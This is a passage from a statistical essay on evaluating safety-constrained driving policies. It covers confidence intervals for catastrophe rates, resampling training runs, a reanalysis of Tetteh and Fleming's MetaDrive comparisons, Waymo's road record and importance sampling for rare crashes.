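The probability of observing at least one catastrophe in 20 episodes is 64% if the true rate is 5%, but only 18% if it is 1%. With 100 episodes, the probability at a true rate of 1% rises to 63%. The bootstrap works worst for policies with few catastrophes, and its error makes them look safer than they are.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found similar problems in AI evaluation at more moderate rates. It examines intervals, including the Wald interval, that are based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large samples follow a normal curve. In simulations with 100 test questions, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Both these intervals and bootstrap intervals were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The paper recommends Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals.

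*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the standard formulas over a range of sample sizes and rates. Wald coverage was consistently below 95%, and exact coverage was almost always above it. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, with a low of 89% for 11 observations and a true success rate of 95%. The paper's preferred formula is the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two successes and two failures to the data before applying the Wald formula. Its coverage never fell below 92.5%.

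The Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 89% at the very low rates that matter for catastrophes. If the true rate is 0.88% and the test has 20 episodes, about 16% of tests will have at least one catastrophe. Even one catastrophe gives an interval that starts at 0.89%, just above the true rate, so coverage is 84%. With three attempts and a true rate of 6%, coverage is only 83%, so *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* is too optimistic in claiming that coverage stays close to 95% with as few as three attempts and rates near 0 or 1.

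These misses are less worrying than those of the bootstrap, because the Wilson interval then overstates the policy's catastrophe rate. For a safety claim, an upper limit that is too low does more harm than a lower limit that is too high. The exact interval is the cautious choice, since its coverage is at least 95% for every true rate if the episodes are independent. It is somewhat wider than the Wilson interval, for example 8.7% to 49.1% instead of 11.2% to 46.9%.

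### What the interval covers

A bootstrap interval applies to one policy, tested in one simulator on scenarios drawn from one stated distribution, with one definition of a catastrophe. It accounts for the chance that the sampled scenarios were unusually easy or hard, but not for a different mix of roads, errors in how the simulator models tyres or brakes, or drivers who behave unlike the simulated ones. Testing more scenarios would narrow the interval without reducing these other uncertainties.

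The interval also omits variation between training runs, which a comparison of two training methods has to include. The Medium baseline with training seed 789 shows how large the resulting mistake could be. In June, this policy had catastrophes in 12 of 20 episodes, with an exact interval of 36% to 81%. In September, a policy trained with the same method and seed had catastrophes in 3 of 50, with an interval of 1% to 17%. The intervals don't overlap, but they can both be correct, because Tetteh and Fleming tested a different policy in September and had changed the test procedure. Each interval estimates the catastrophe rate of one policy under one test procedure, not the rate for PPO-Lagrangian on Medium in general.

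Choosing a policy by its test result makes both its estimated catastrophe rate and the interval too optimistic. For example, the September policy with training seed 789 stands out only because its average cost, 36, was the lowest. If the evaluator cannot test the chosen policy on fresh scenarios, a simple correction is to divide the 5% risk of error by the number of policies compared. If the best of ten policies had no catastrophes in 20 episodes, this correction raises the exact upper limit from 16.8% to 25.9%.

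## Comparing two training methods: resampling runs, scenarios and episodes

A bootstrap over episodes describes one trained policy. In June, Tetteh and Fleming claimed that adding the vision-language signal to PPO-Lagrangian produces safer drivers on Medium. That claim is about a training method, so it is true only if the difference recurs when someone trains new policies with both methods. The only evidence on whether it does is how much the results vary between training runs.

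### Why one training run is not enough

In September, Tetteh and Fleming trained ten baseline policies on Hard with the same settings but different training seeds. On the same 50 scenarios, the policies' catastrophe rates ranged from 14% to 60%. A researcher who had trained only the worst policy could have tested it on 10,000 episodes and measured its rate to within a percentage point, but that rate would still have been almost twice the method's average of 31.6%.

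All the episodes of one run share the same network weights. If the policy has learned to cut corners, it cuts them in every episode, so the outcomes within a run are positively correlated. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same run. With $m$ episodes per run, the variance of the method's pooled rate grows by the factor $1 + (m-1)\rho$, as it did for scenarios from one driving task. This factor is the design effect. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

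The variance also splits into two parts, as it did for repeated drives on the same roads. With $r$ runs of $m$ episodes each, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{rm}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the policies' true catastrophe rates and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2$ is the average variance between episodes of the same policy. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, five runs leave a standard error of 5.4 points even with unlimited episodes.

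### Resampling whole runs

The run-level bootstrap treats each training run as one observation:

1. Compute the catastrophe rate of every run.
2. From the $r$ runs of the first method, draw $r$ runs with replacement and average their rates.
3. Do the same for the second method, with a separate draw.
4. Subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

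Resampling whole runs keeps each run's episodes together, so the interval accounts for the correlation between them. The usual reference for intervals over a handful of runs is *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Tetteh and Fleming cite it in both papers, although in June they described their own bootstrap as resampling episodes.

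### The June result, run by run

The June claim rests on ten policies, each tested in 20 episodes on Medium.

| Training seed | Baseline | Vision-language variant |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 25% | 15% |
| 123 | 45% | 25% |
| 456 | 60% | 40% |
| 789 | 60% | 15% |
| 2024 | 15% | 35% |
| Average | 41% | 26% |

The difference is −15 percentage points. Apart from the published interval, the figures below are not in the paper. We calculated them from these ten rates.

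| Calculation | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Treating all 200 episodes as independent | −28 to −2 |
| Run-level percentile bootstrap | −33 to +3 |
| t interval over runs | −40 to +10 |
| Published interval | −26 to −5 |

The t interval is the widest because it allows for the error in estimating the spread from only five runs. Both intervals that use runs as the unit include zero, so the results from these ten policies are consistent with the variant being much safer on Medium or no safer.

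The widening is explained by the design effect, which is the variance of a method's average rate divided by the variance that independent episodes would give. It is about 3.5 for the baseline, whose rates vary a lot between runs, so its 100 episodes are equivalent to about 29 independent ones. For the variant it is about 1.35, so the 100 episodes are equivalent to about 74. The difference between the methods also depends heavily on single runs. It would be about 10 points without one of the two baseline runs at 60%, and more than 21 without the baseline run at 15%.

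### Two kinds of interval in one table

The published interval for Medium is narrower than even the interval calculated by treating all episodes as independent. This may be because Tetteh and Fleming matched the two methods' episodes before resampling them, or because they reported a 90% interval, which would run from about −26 to −4. Neither approach would account for differences between runs.

Another row of the same table seems to use a different unit. For it, Tetteh and Fleming retrained the variant on Hard with a starting penalty weight of 0.5 instead of 0.001. The five new policies had catastrophe rates of 0%, 30%, 55%, 30% and 10%, compared with 35%, 35%, 15%, 35% and 45% for the baseline. We can calculate both kinds of interval for this row and two others, using a normal approximation that may be off by about a percentage point.

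| June comparison | Published | Episodes as the unit | Runs as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −26 to −5 | −28 to −2 | −33 to +3 |
| Hard, higher starting weight | −26 to +11 | −21 to +5 | −27 to +11 |
| Bullet Safety-Gym | −9.2 to +3.3 | −8.6 to +3.6 | −7.0 to +2.0 |

The Hard row matches resampling by run almost exactly, while the Bullet row matches resampling by episode, so the June table appears to mix units. Only the Medium row was marked as significant. Resampling that row by run as well would have left the table with no significant results.

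On Bullet, the run-level interval is narrower than the episode-level one. This can happen because six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs, and these six happened to be more alike than chance alone would usually make them. The claim is about a training method, so an evaluator should resample runs regardless of which interval is narrower.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise if the choice of method had no effect. In that case, all $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ ways of splitting the ten June rates into two groups of five would be equally likely. In 29 of them, the group labelled as the variant has an average at least 15 points below the other, so the one-sided p-value is $29/252$, or about 0.12. The two-sided p-value, which counts differences of at least 15 points in either direction, is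 0.23.

The observed split is always one of the possible splits, so the p-value can't be lower than one divided by the number of splits. With three runs per method there are 20 splits, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the one-sided p-value is 0.05 and the two-sided p-value is 0.10.

The run-level bootstrap has no such floor, and its intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. If two methods are equally safe and each has three runs, there is still a 10% chance that all three runs of one method will have higher rates than all three of the other. Every resampled difference then has the same sign, so the interval excludes zero. The last column below gives the approximate share of 95% percentile intervals that would contain the true difference if the runs' rates were normally distributed.

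| Runs per method | Possible splits | Lowest one-sided p-value | Coverage of the run-level interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 82% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 88% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 92% |

With five runs or fewer, a t interval or a permutation test is therefore a useful check on the bootstrap.

When a p-value is the lowest possible for a design, it shows that the two groups did not overlap, but not why. In June, Tetteh and Fleming compared training costs on FormulaOne with and without the confidence factor, and three runs of each gave a p-value of 0.30. They later compared five runs with the factor to the original three without it, and the p-value dropped to 1/56, the lowest possible for that design. In September, they explained that the five-run set also differed in how they had calibrated the factor and how often CLIP scored an image. The p-value also depended on the averaging,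 at 1/56 for the last ten training epochs but 2/56 for the final one. For the runs that differed only in the confidence factor, it was still 0.30 at the final epoch.

### The September results

In September, Tetteh and Fleming computed all their intervals for differences in catastrophe rate by resampling runs. They tested each MetaDrive policy in 50 episodes and each Bullet policy in 200.

| Setting | Runs per method | Baseline | Variant | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
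|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The June finding on Medium has disappeared, although the new interval still includes a reduction of almost 9 points. On Easy, the variant looks considerably worse. Its three runs had catastrophes in 20%, 28% and 50% of episodes, compared with 10%, 12% and 20% for the three baseline runs. Since no variant run did better than any baseline run, no resample could show the variant doing better, and the interval was almost certain to exclude zero. An exact permutation test gives a one-sided p-value of 2/20, because the tie at 20% allows two equally extreme splits. Tetteh and Fleming rightly call this an important adverse result and say that three runs are too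 few for an exact test to confirm it.

The reduction on Hard has better support. A t interval over its twenty runs goes from about −23 to −1.5, and a two-sided permutation test, using a normal approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.03. Part of the reduction may come from cars that hardly moved, as the inactive episodes showed, but that concerns only its cause.

Tetteh and Fleming also point out that the variant had the lower rate for nine of the ten training seeds on Hard. Sharing a training seed did not make two runs alike, so these are not ten controlled comparisons. The correlation between the matched rates is −0.29, so the variant did, if anything, slightly better on the seeds where the baseline did badly. Two runs with the same seed may start from the same network weights, but their different rewards soon make them diverge. The pairs are therefore close to arbitrary, and it is better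 to treat the runs as two separate groups, as the published interval does.

### How much retraining alone changes the result

Tetteh and Fleming accidentally measured directly how much chance in training affects catastrophe rates. They had trained a second set of MetaDrive policies to test a different calibration of the confidence factor, then found that the calibration had never taken effect. The second set therefore repeated the first, with five runs per setting, yet its catastrophe rates differed from those of the first set by 7 to 8 points.

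| Setting | Baseline | Variant, first set | Variant, repeat | Variant, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% | 28.0% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 24.6% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | 27.6% | 22.1% |

None of these differences is surprising given the spread between runs. On Hard, individual runs across both sets ranged from 0% to 48%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. With ten runs in one set and five in the other, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, and the observed difference was 8.2 points.

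On Hard, the repeat set alone gives a reduction of 4 points instead of 12. Pooling both sets gives a reduction of 9.5 points, with a t interval for the change from about −21 to +2 points. On Easy, the pooled rate is still twice the baseline's.

Results with two other wordings of the CLIP descriptions also support a real reduction on Hard. Their catastrophe rates were 22.2% and 20.4% over ten runs each, so every version of the variant had a lower average than the baseline. But all these comparisons use the same ten baseline runs, and if those runs had unusually high rates by chance, every comparison overstates the benefit. Without its one run at 60%, the baseline average falls from 31.6% to 28.4%, close to the repeat set's 27.6%. The vision-language variant probably reduces catastrophes on Hard, but the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to about 20 points. Ten more baseline runs would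 be more informative than ten more runs of the variant.

Fixing the training seed does not remove this variation either. In June, Tetteh and Fleming expected runs with the same seed to reproduce returns within 1% and costs within 15%. In September, they reported that returns on FormulaOne had differed by as much as 47% between identically configured runs. In one pair with the same seed and configuration, average cost over the last ten epochs was 32.6 in the first run and 12.1 in the second.

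### Why the Medium result changed

Between the two papers, the difference on Medium went from −15 to +2 points. Chance in training could explain this change even if the better test procedure had no effect. Given the spread between runs in both papers, the 17-point change has a standard error of about 12 points. If the true difference were the same both times, a change at least this large would occur about one time in six.

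Tetteh and Fleming also tested different policies, raised the number of episodes per run from 20 to 50, fixed the traffic and used a new simulator for every episode. They list the size of the scenario pool as another difference, which contradicts the June account. They conclude that the comparison shows how sensitive the result is to the evaluation design but does not isolate a single cause.

Some apparent changes in training may only be corrections to the description. The June appendix gives 2,000 steps per epoch and the September appendix gives 20,000. However, both papers report a million training steps, and the 50-epoch budget in the June paper gives that total only with 20,000 steps per epoch.

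To find the cause, an evaluator would retest the ten policies from June, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The likely explanation would be the new training runs if the old policies still showed a 15-point difference under the final procedure, or the old test if the difference vanished. This requires no retraining. Running ten policies for 50 episodes each takes at most 500,000 steps, or about an hour and a half at the speed of the baseline's training on Medium.

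### When all runs share the same scenarios

Every MetaDrive policy in September drove the same 50 scenarios, so the outcomes form a table with one row for each run and one column for each scenario. The run-level bootstrap resamples the rows and keeps the columns fixed. Its interval therefore applies to new training runs tested on these 50 scenarios, but not to new scenarios.

This matters if the advantage of one method depends on the road. Let $\sigma_{\times}$ be the standard deviation, across scenarios, of the true difference between the methods. With $r$ runs per method and $s$ shared scenarios, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

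$$\frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_{\times}^2}{s} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{rs}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2$ is the variance that remains once the run and scenario are known. Suppose $\sigma_{\times}$ is 30 points because the variant helps at roundabouts but does harm on ramps. This variation contributes 6.7 points to the standard error with 20 scenarios and 2.1 points with 200. More training runs would not reduce this contribution.

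To include variation from both runs and scenarios, the evaluator resamples them together. Each resample draws runs separately for each method, then draws one list of scenarios and applies it to every run. If scenario 12 is drawn twice, it counts twice for every policy. The resulting interval is somewhat too wide because resampling both runs and scenarios counts the randomness of individual episodes twice. Drawing a separate list of scenarios for each run would wrongly treat a scenario's difficulty as chance affecting only one policy, when every policy drove the same scenarios.

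Testing both methods on the same scenarios also makes the comparison more precise, because a road that is hard for both raises both rates and cancels out of the difference. Suppose two policies drive the same 50 scenarios. Both have a catastrophe on 10 of them, only the first on 8, only the second on 2, and neither on 30. Their rates are 36% and 24%. If we ignore the matching, the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. If we account for it, the margin is about 12 points, because only the 10 scenarios with different outcomes add uncertainty.

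Matching works only if both policies are tested in the same situation. In June they drove the same roads in different traffic, which weakened the match, and on Bullet no match was possible. Even a perfect match removes only the effect of the scenarios. Both policies still come from particular training runs, so the first term of the formula does not change.

### A test with 1,000 paired scenarios

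Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, used far more scenarios. They added a small network that predicts how many steps remain until the next safety violation and passes its prediction to the driving policy. They tried this with five constrained training methods on recorded scenes from Waymo and nuPlan, replayed in MetaDrive. For each dataset, they trained on 5,000 scenes and tested on 1,000 others.

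Keswani and Bhattacharyya used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each method with and without the predictor. The test ranks the differences between the two versions on each scenario by size, then checks whether the positive or the negative differences have the higher ranks. It does not need a normal distribution, which suits driving costs. But it uses only the order of the differences, so a cost of 400 counts for little more than the next highest cost.

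For PPO-Lagrangian on the Waymo scenes, the predictor raised the success rate from 81% to 90% and lowered the average cost from 2.03 to 1.54. With 1,000 scenarios, the 9-point gain in success has a margin of error of at most about 3 points, which is strong evidence that one set of trained policies does better than the other on such roads.

A test across scenarios cannot show whether retraining would give the same result, however many scenarios it includes. If success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, the difference between one run of each method would have a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain of 9 points could plausibly be due to chance.

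The rest of their results make this a practical concern. They ran 20 tests, covering cost and success for five methods on two collections. Fourteen differences were significant, but in four of those the results were worse with the predictor. On the nuPlan scenes it lowered PPO-Lagrangian's success rate from 72% to 66%, and for another method it raised the average cost from 2.49 to 5.17. Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that the benefit depends on the training method and the data, but differences between training runs could also produce this mixture of significant gains and losses. Several training runs for each combination of method and data would distinguish between the two explanations.

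### Several comparisons at once

The September table contains four comparisons. If the variant made no difference in any of them and each interval had a 5% risk of wrongly excluding zero, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 19%. Run-level bootstrap intervals have lower coverage at these numbers of runs, which raises that chance to about 40%.

Dividing the 5% risk equally among the four comparisons lowers the cut-off for each p-value to 0.0125. The reduction on Hard has a p-value of about 0.03, so it does not pass. Its t interval with the same correction goes from about −26 to +2.

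Of the three MetaDrive settings, Tetteh and Fleming emphasised Medium in June, when Hard showed no clear effect, and Hard in September, when Medium showed no clear effect. Readers therefore have good reason to suspect that the results decided Tetteh and Fleming's choice of setting. The correction would be too harsh if they had named Hard as their main test before seeing any results, because reporting three other comparisons does not weaken a planned one. Evaluators can avoid suspicion of choosing a setting after the fact by writing down one setting, one severity threshold and one direction of effect before the final test, and labelling everything else as exploratory.

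### How many runs to plan

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, $\Delta$, and the standard deviation of the measured rates between runs, $\sigma$. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$, the number per method is about

$$r = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With the 13-point deviation from Hard, this gives about 18 runs per method for a 12-point difference and more than 70 for a 6-point difference, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

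Longer tests help a little. At a catastrophe rate of about 25%, chance in a 50-episode test accounts for roughly 6 of the 13 points, and the true rates of the policies vary by about 11.5. (The two parts add as squares.)

| Episodes per run | Runs per method for a 12-point difference |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25 |
| 50 | 18 |
| 200 | 15 |
| Unlimited | 14 |

Going from 20 to 50 episodes saves seven runs per method, but going beyond 200 saves almost none. The table doesn't account for how much the difference between the methods varies from road to road, so a claim about new roads still requires many different scenarios.

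With ten runs per method, the power to detect a 12-point difference is only about 54%. When power is this low, significant results also tend to overstate the true difference. At this spread, the interval excludes zero only if the measured difference is more than about 11 points. If the true reduction on Hard were 6 points, any significant result in the right direction would therefore be at least nearly double the true value. This is another reason to think the 12.2 points is likely an overestimate.

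Training each method eighteen times on Hard would have taken about 190 GPU-hours, based on the averages Tetteh and Fleming report of 4.7 hours per baseline run and 5.8 hours per variant run. That is a small part of the 4,222 GPU-hours of training they recorded for the whole study. A single FormulaOne run took around 20 hours, so leaving out ten of those would have freed enough time for the entire comparison on Hard.

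## Estimating catastrophes too rare for ordinary episodes

Counting catastrophes works in MetaDrive because the policies there fail often. In September, Tetteh and Fleming's baseline had catastrophes in 26% of its 250 drives on Medium. A drive lasts at most 100 seconds, which is about 0.7 miles at 40 km/h, so at that speed the policy averaged at least one catastrophe every 2.7 miles. American drivers in 2013 had one reported injury per 1.3 million miles and one death per 92 million. A MetaDrive catastrophe is not the same as an injury, but a difference in definition could not explain a gap of half a million times. At human rates, 250 short drives would almost certainly contain no injuries, and even 250,000 would usually contain none.

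### How many miles without a failure

The calculation behind the upper limit for a test with no catastrophes also gives the distance such a test has to cover. If every mile carries the same independent probability $F$ of a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed to claim with confidence $C$ that the failure rate is below $F$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $F$ per mile takes about $3/F$ miles without a failure, which is the rule of three solved for distance. For the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock reached the same number in their 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

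The 275 million miles is a minimum, because one death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A car also has to be much safer than a human driver to have a good chance of passing. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% if the car is twice as safe and 74% if it is ten times as safe.

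Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for two harder tasks, which allow for failures along the way.

| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show the rate is no higher | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% below the human one (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
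| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone. In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor objects that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds such a car without taking precautions, so a more realistic question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

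Suppose a car causes either 0.1 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers who are 90% sure of the lower rate need 39 million fatality-free miles to become 95% sure, while those who start at 50% need 155 million. The objection is right that prior evidence can greatly reduce the test driving needed, but someone has to justify the initial 90%. The same contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

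### The record on real roads

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi operator that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers on similar streets. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals are exact Poisson intervals, the method Waymo uses.

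| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 |

Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance. Even the upper end of the interval for Waymo, about 9 crashes, is 85% below that. The difference is large enough to be convincing, although Waymo's three crashes give only a rough idea of its rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. This fits the RAND calculation, since human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

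Human and robotaxi crash records are hard to compare, because robotaxi operators have had to report contacts so minor that no human driver would call the police. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the narrative of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of the 736 incidents in their final sample, which covered several operators, were possibly reportable.

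IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, with an exact interval of about 0.99 to 1.63, and 68% below the human rate. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. For injury crashes alone it was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, which is reassuring because the two analyses aligned the records differently.

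Waymo pools all its software releases in these rates instead of measuring a single frozen policy, so a change that made the newest release worse could take a long time to show. Road data also arrive after deployment, but the evaluator of a new policy wants an estimate before anyone rides in the car.

A simulator can supply the miles sooner, but it takes a lot of computing. At MetaDrive's top speed of 300 steps a second and an average driving speed of 40 km/h, 275 million miles would take one computer about 42 years. A thousand computers could do it in about two weeks, but the test would have to be repeated after every change to the policy.

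### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

Most simulated miles teach the evaluator nothing, because nothing dangerous happens in them. Importance sampling spends more of the test on dangerous scenarios and then corrects for having done so:

1. Write down the true distribution $p(x)$, the probability of each scenario $x$ in the traffic the claim covers.
2. Choose a sampling distribution $q(x)$ that makes dangerous scenarios more common.
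3. Draw $n$ scenarios from $q$ and run the policy in each.
4. Give each catastrophe the weight $w = p(x)/q(x)$, and give every other drive zero.
5. Add up these values and divide by $n$.

The estimated catastrophe rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. If a scenario is 500 times as common in the test as in real traffic, each crash in it counts for 1/500. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives some chance to every scenario in which a catastrophe can happen.

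For example, suppose another car cuts in sharply in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios. The policy crashes in 10% of these and never otherwise, so its true catastrophe rate is 0.01%. An ordinary test of 1,000 drives would expect 0.1 crashes and would usually find none. The evaluator instead makes half the scenarios cut-ins. Each cut-in then has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and each ordinary scenario a weight of $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$. A typical test has 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, which gives

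$$\hat{p} = \frac{50 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.01\%$$

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 526,000 drives for the same precision.

### One crash with a large weight

Now suppose the policy also crashes in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary scenarios, perhaps because it misreads a certain kind of ramp. The true rate is now about 0.02%. The test includes only 500 ordinary scenarios, so it has about a 5% chance of containing one of these crashes.

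If it contains none, the estimate stays at about 0.01%, half the true value. If it contains one, that crash raises the estimate by $1.998/1000$, or 0.2 percentage points, to 0.21%, ten times the true value. The estimate is correct when averaged over many tests, but almost every test is badly wrong, and 95% of them make the policy look safer than it is.

A useful check is the effective number of catastrophes, $(\sum w_i c_i)^2 / \sum (w_i c_i)^2$. With fifty crashes of equal weight, it is 50. Adding the one heavy crash lowers it to 1.1, because the estimate then depends almost entirely on that crash.

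The check cannot reveal a problem if the heavily weighted crash is missing from the sample, so the evaluator should also calculate a separate upper limit on the crash rate in the scenarios the test did not favour. In this example, 500 ordinary drives without a crash rule out only rates above 0.6%, which is sixty times the headline estimate. Importance sampling made the test far more precise for cut-ins but did not improve its precision for ordinary scenarios. The low overall estimate therefore relies on outside evidence that ordinary scenarios are safe.

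The choice of $q$ is therefore the most important part of the method. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes building $q$ as a mixture, with one component around the most likely scenario in each dangerous region. A $q$ centred only on cut-ins would rarely draw the ramps that caused the problem above. The approach needs a list of the dangerous regions, which is often unavailable for a learned policy.

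### Learning where a policy fails

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to identify dangerous scenarios by predicting the probability $f(x)$ that a policy fails in scenario $x$. The finished policy fails too rarely to provide training examples, so the network learns from failures already recorded during training, when earlier versions of the policy performed worse. This works if the early versions fail in the same sorts of scenarios as the final one, only more often.

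The researchers tested the idea on a car in the racing simulator TORCS, where a failure was any collision with a wall, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. They first searched for a failure by drawing a batch of scenarios, running the policy in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating until the policy failed. The table gives medians for this search over five policies in each domain. It also gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 of its true value in 95% of repeated tests.

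| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and testing it on the same number of random episodes would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no failure. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the scenarios in which earlier versions had failed. This often helped, but for one humanoid policy it found no failures, because the policy had learned to handle those scenarios but still had other faults.

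The last two rows concern a different task, finding crashes. A search that finds a crash every five drives doesn't measure how often the car crashes in traffic, and reading its result as a 20% crash rate would overstate the median driving policy's rate by a factor of 200. The evaluator can correct for this by reweighting the results only if they know how likely the search was to pick each scenario. A search that always moves toward the worst case it can find has no chance of picking most scenarios. The crashes it finds are valuable for debugging, and they prove that the rate is not zero.

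To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues sampled scenarios at random, with probabilities they could calculate. They showed that, if the predictions are right, the estimate is most precise when $q$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The program draws a scenario from the normal generator and runs it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Otherwise, it discards the scenario and draws again. A scenario with a predicted risk of 4% has a 20% chance of being run, while one with a risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance. Each run's weight is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over many generated scenarios, divided by $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Computing that average requires no driving, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the probability of a particular map, so the method would suit a procedural generator like MetaDrive's.

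Uesato and colleagues could check the accuracy of the estimates because they had measured the true rates with 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. Estimating the rate took 14 times fewer episodes for driving and 34 times fewer for the humanoid, while finding a failure took about 200 and 3,100 times fewer. Estimating is harder because the sample has to cover every way of failing, whereas a search only has to find one.

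If the network wrongly predicts that a scenario is safe, the program will rarely run it, and most tests will underestimate the failure rate, as with the ramp. The researchers expect a network trained on weaker policies to overestimate danger instead. They also suggest running an ordinary test alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures, but this protects against missed failures only if they are common.

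### Danger that develops during a drive

Uesato and colleagues chose only the starting conditions. In traffic, much of the danger comes from what other drivers do later, so an evaluator may want to change those drivers' behaviour at every step. The weight is then the product of the ratios from every step, and it can grow quickly. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight is almost 14,000.

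Changing the traffic only at critical moments keeps most of the ratios at 1, but someone has to identify those moments. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to find out which actions lead to a crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this because nearly every recorded step is harmless and the crash signal almost never appears. The dense version starts from critical situations, deletes the uncritical states from each recorded drive and joins the remaining ones. This places the few decisions that led to a crash directly before it, so the algorithm can trace the crash back to them.

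### The bootstrap on weighted drives

To bootstrap a weighted estimate, the evaluator resamples whole drives, keeping each outcome with its weight, and recomputes the weighted average each time. The result is reliable only if the weights in the sample are representative.

In the cut-in example, a typical test has fifty crashes, each with a weight of 0.002. About 95% of the resamples contain between 37 and 64 crashes, so the 95% interval runs from 0.007% to 0.013%. If the policy also has the ramp fault, its true rate is 0.02%, which is outside the interval. As in a test with no catastrophes, the bootstrap cannot resample a type of crash that did not occur in the test. The failure is harder to notice here because the test has many crashes and the interval looks reasonable.

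In the 5% of tests that do include a ramp crash, about 37% of resamples leave it out, 37% include it once, and the rest include it two or more times. The interval then runs from about 0.008% to 0.61%, which contains the true rate, but the upper end is more than 70 times the lower. Across all tests, with or without a ramp crash, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 5% of the time. The evaluator could instead compute exact intervals separately for cut-ins and ordinary scenarios, then multiply each by its share of traffic. This would show the 0.6% limit for ordinary scenarios.

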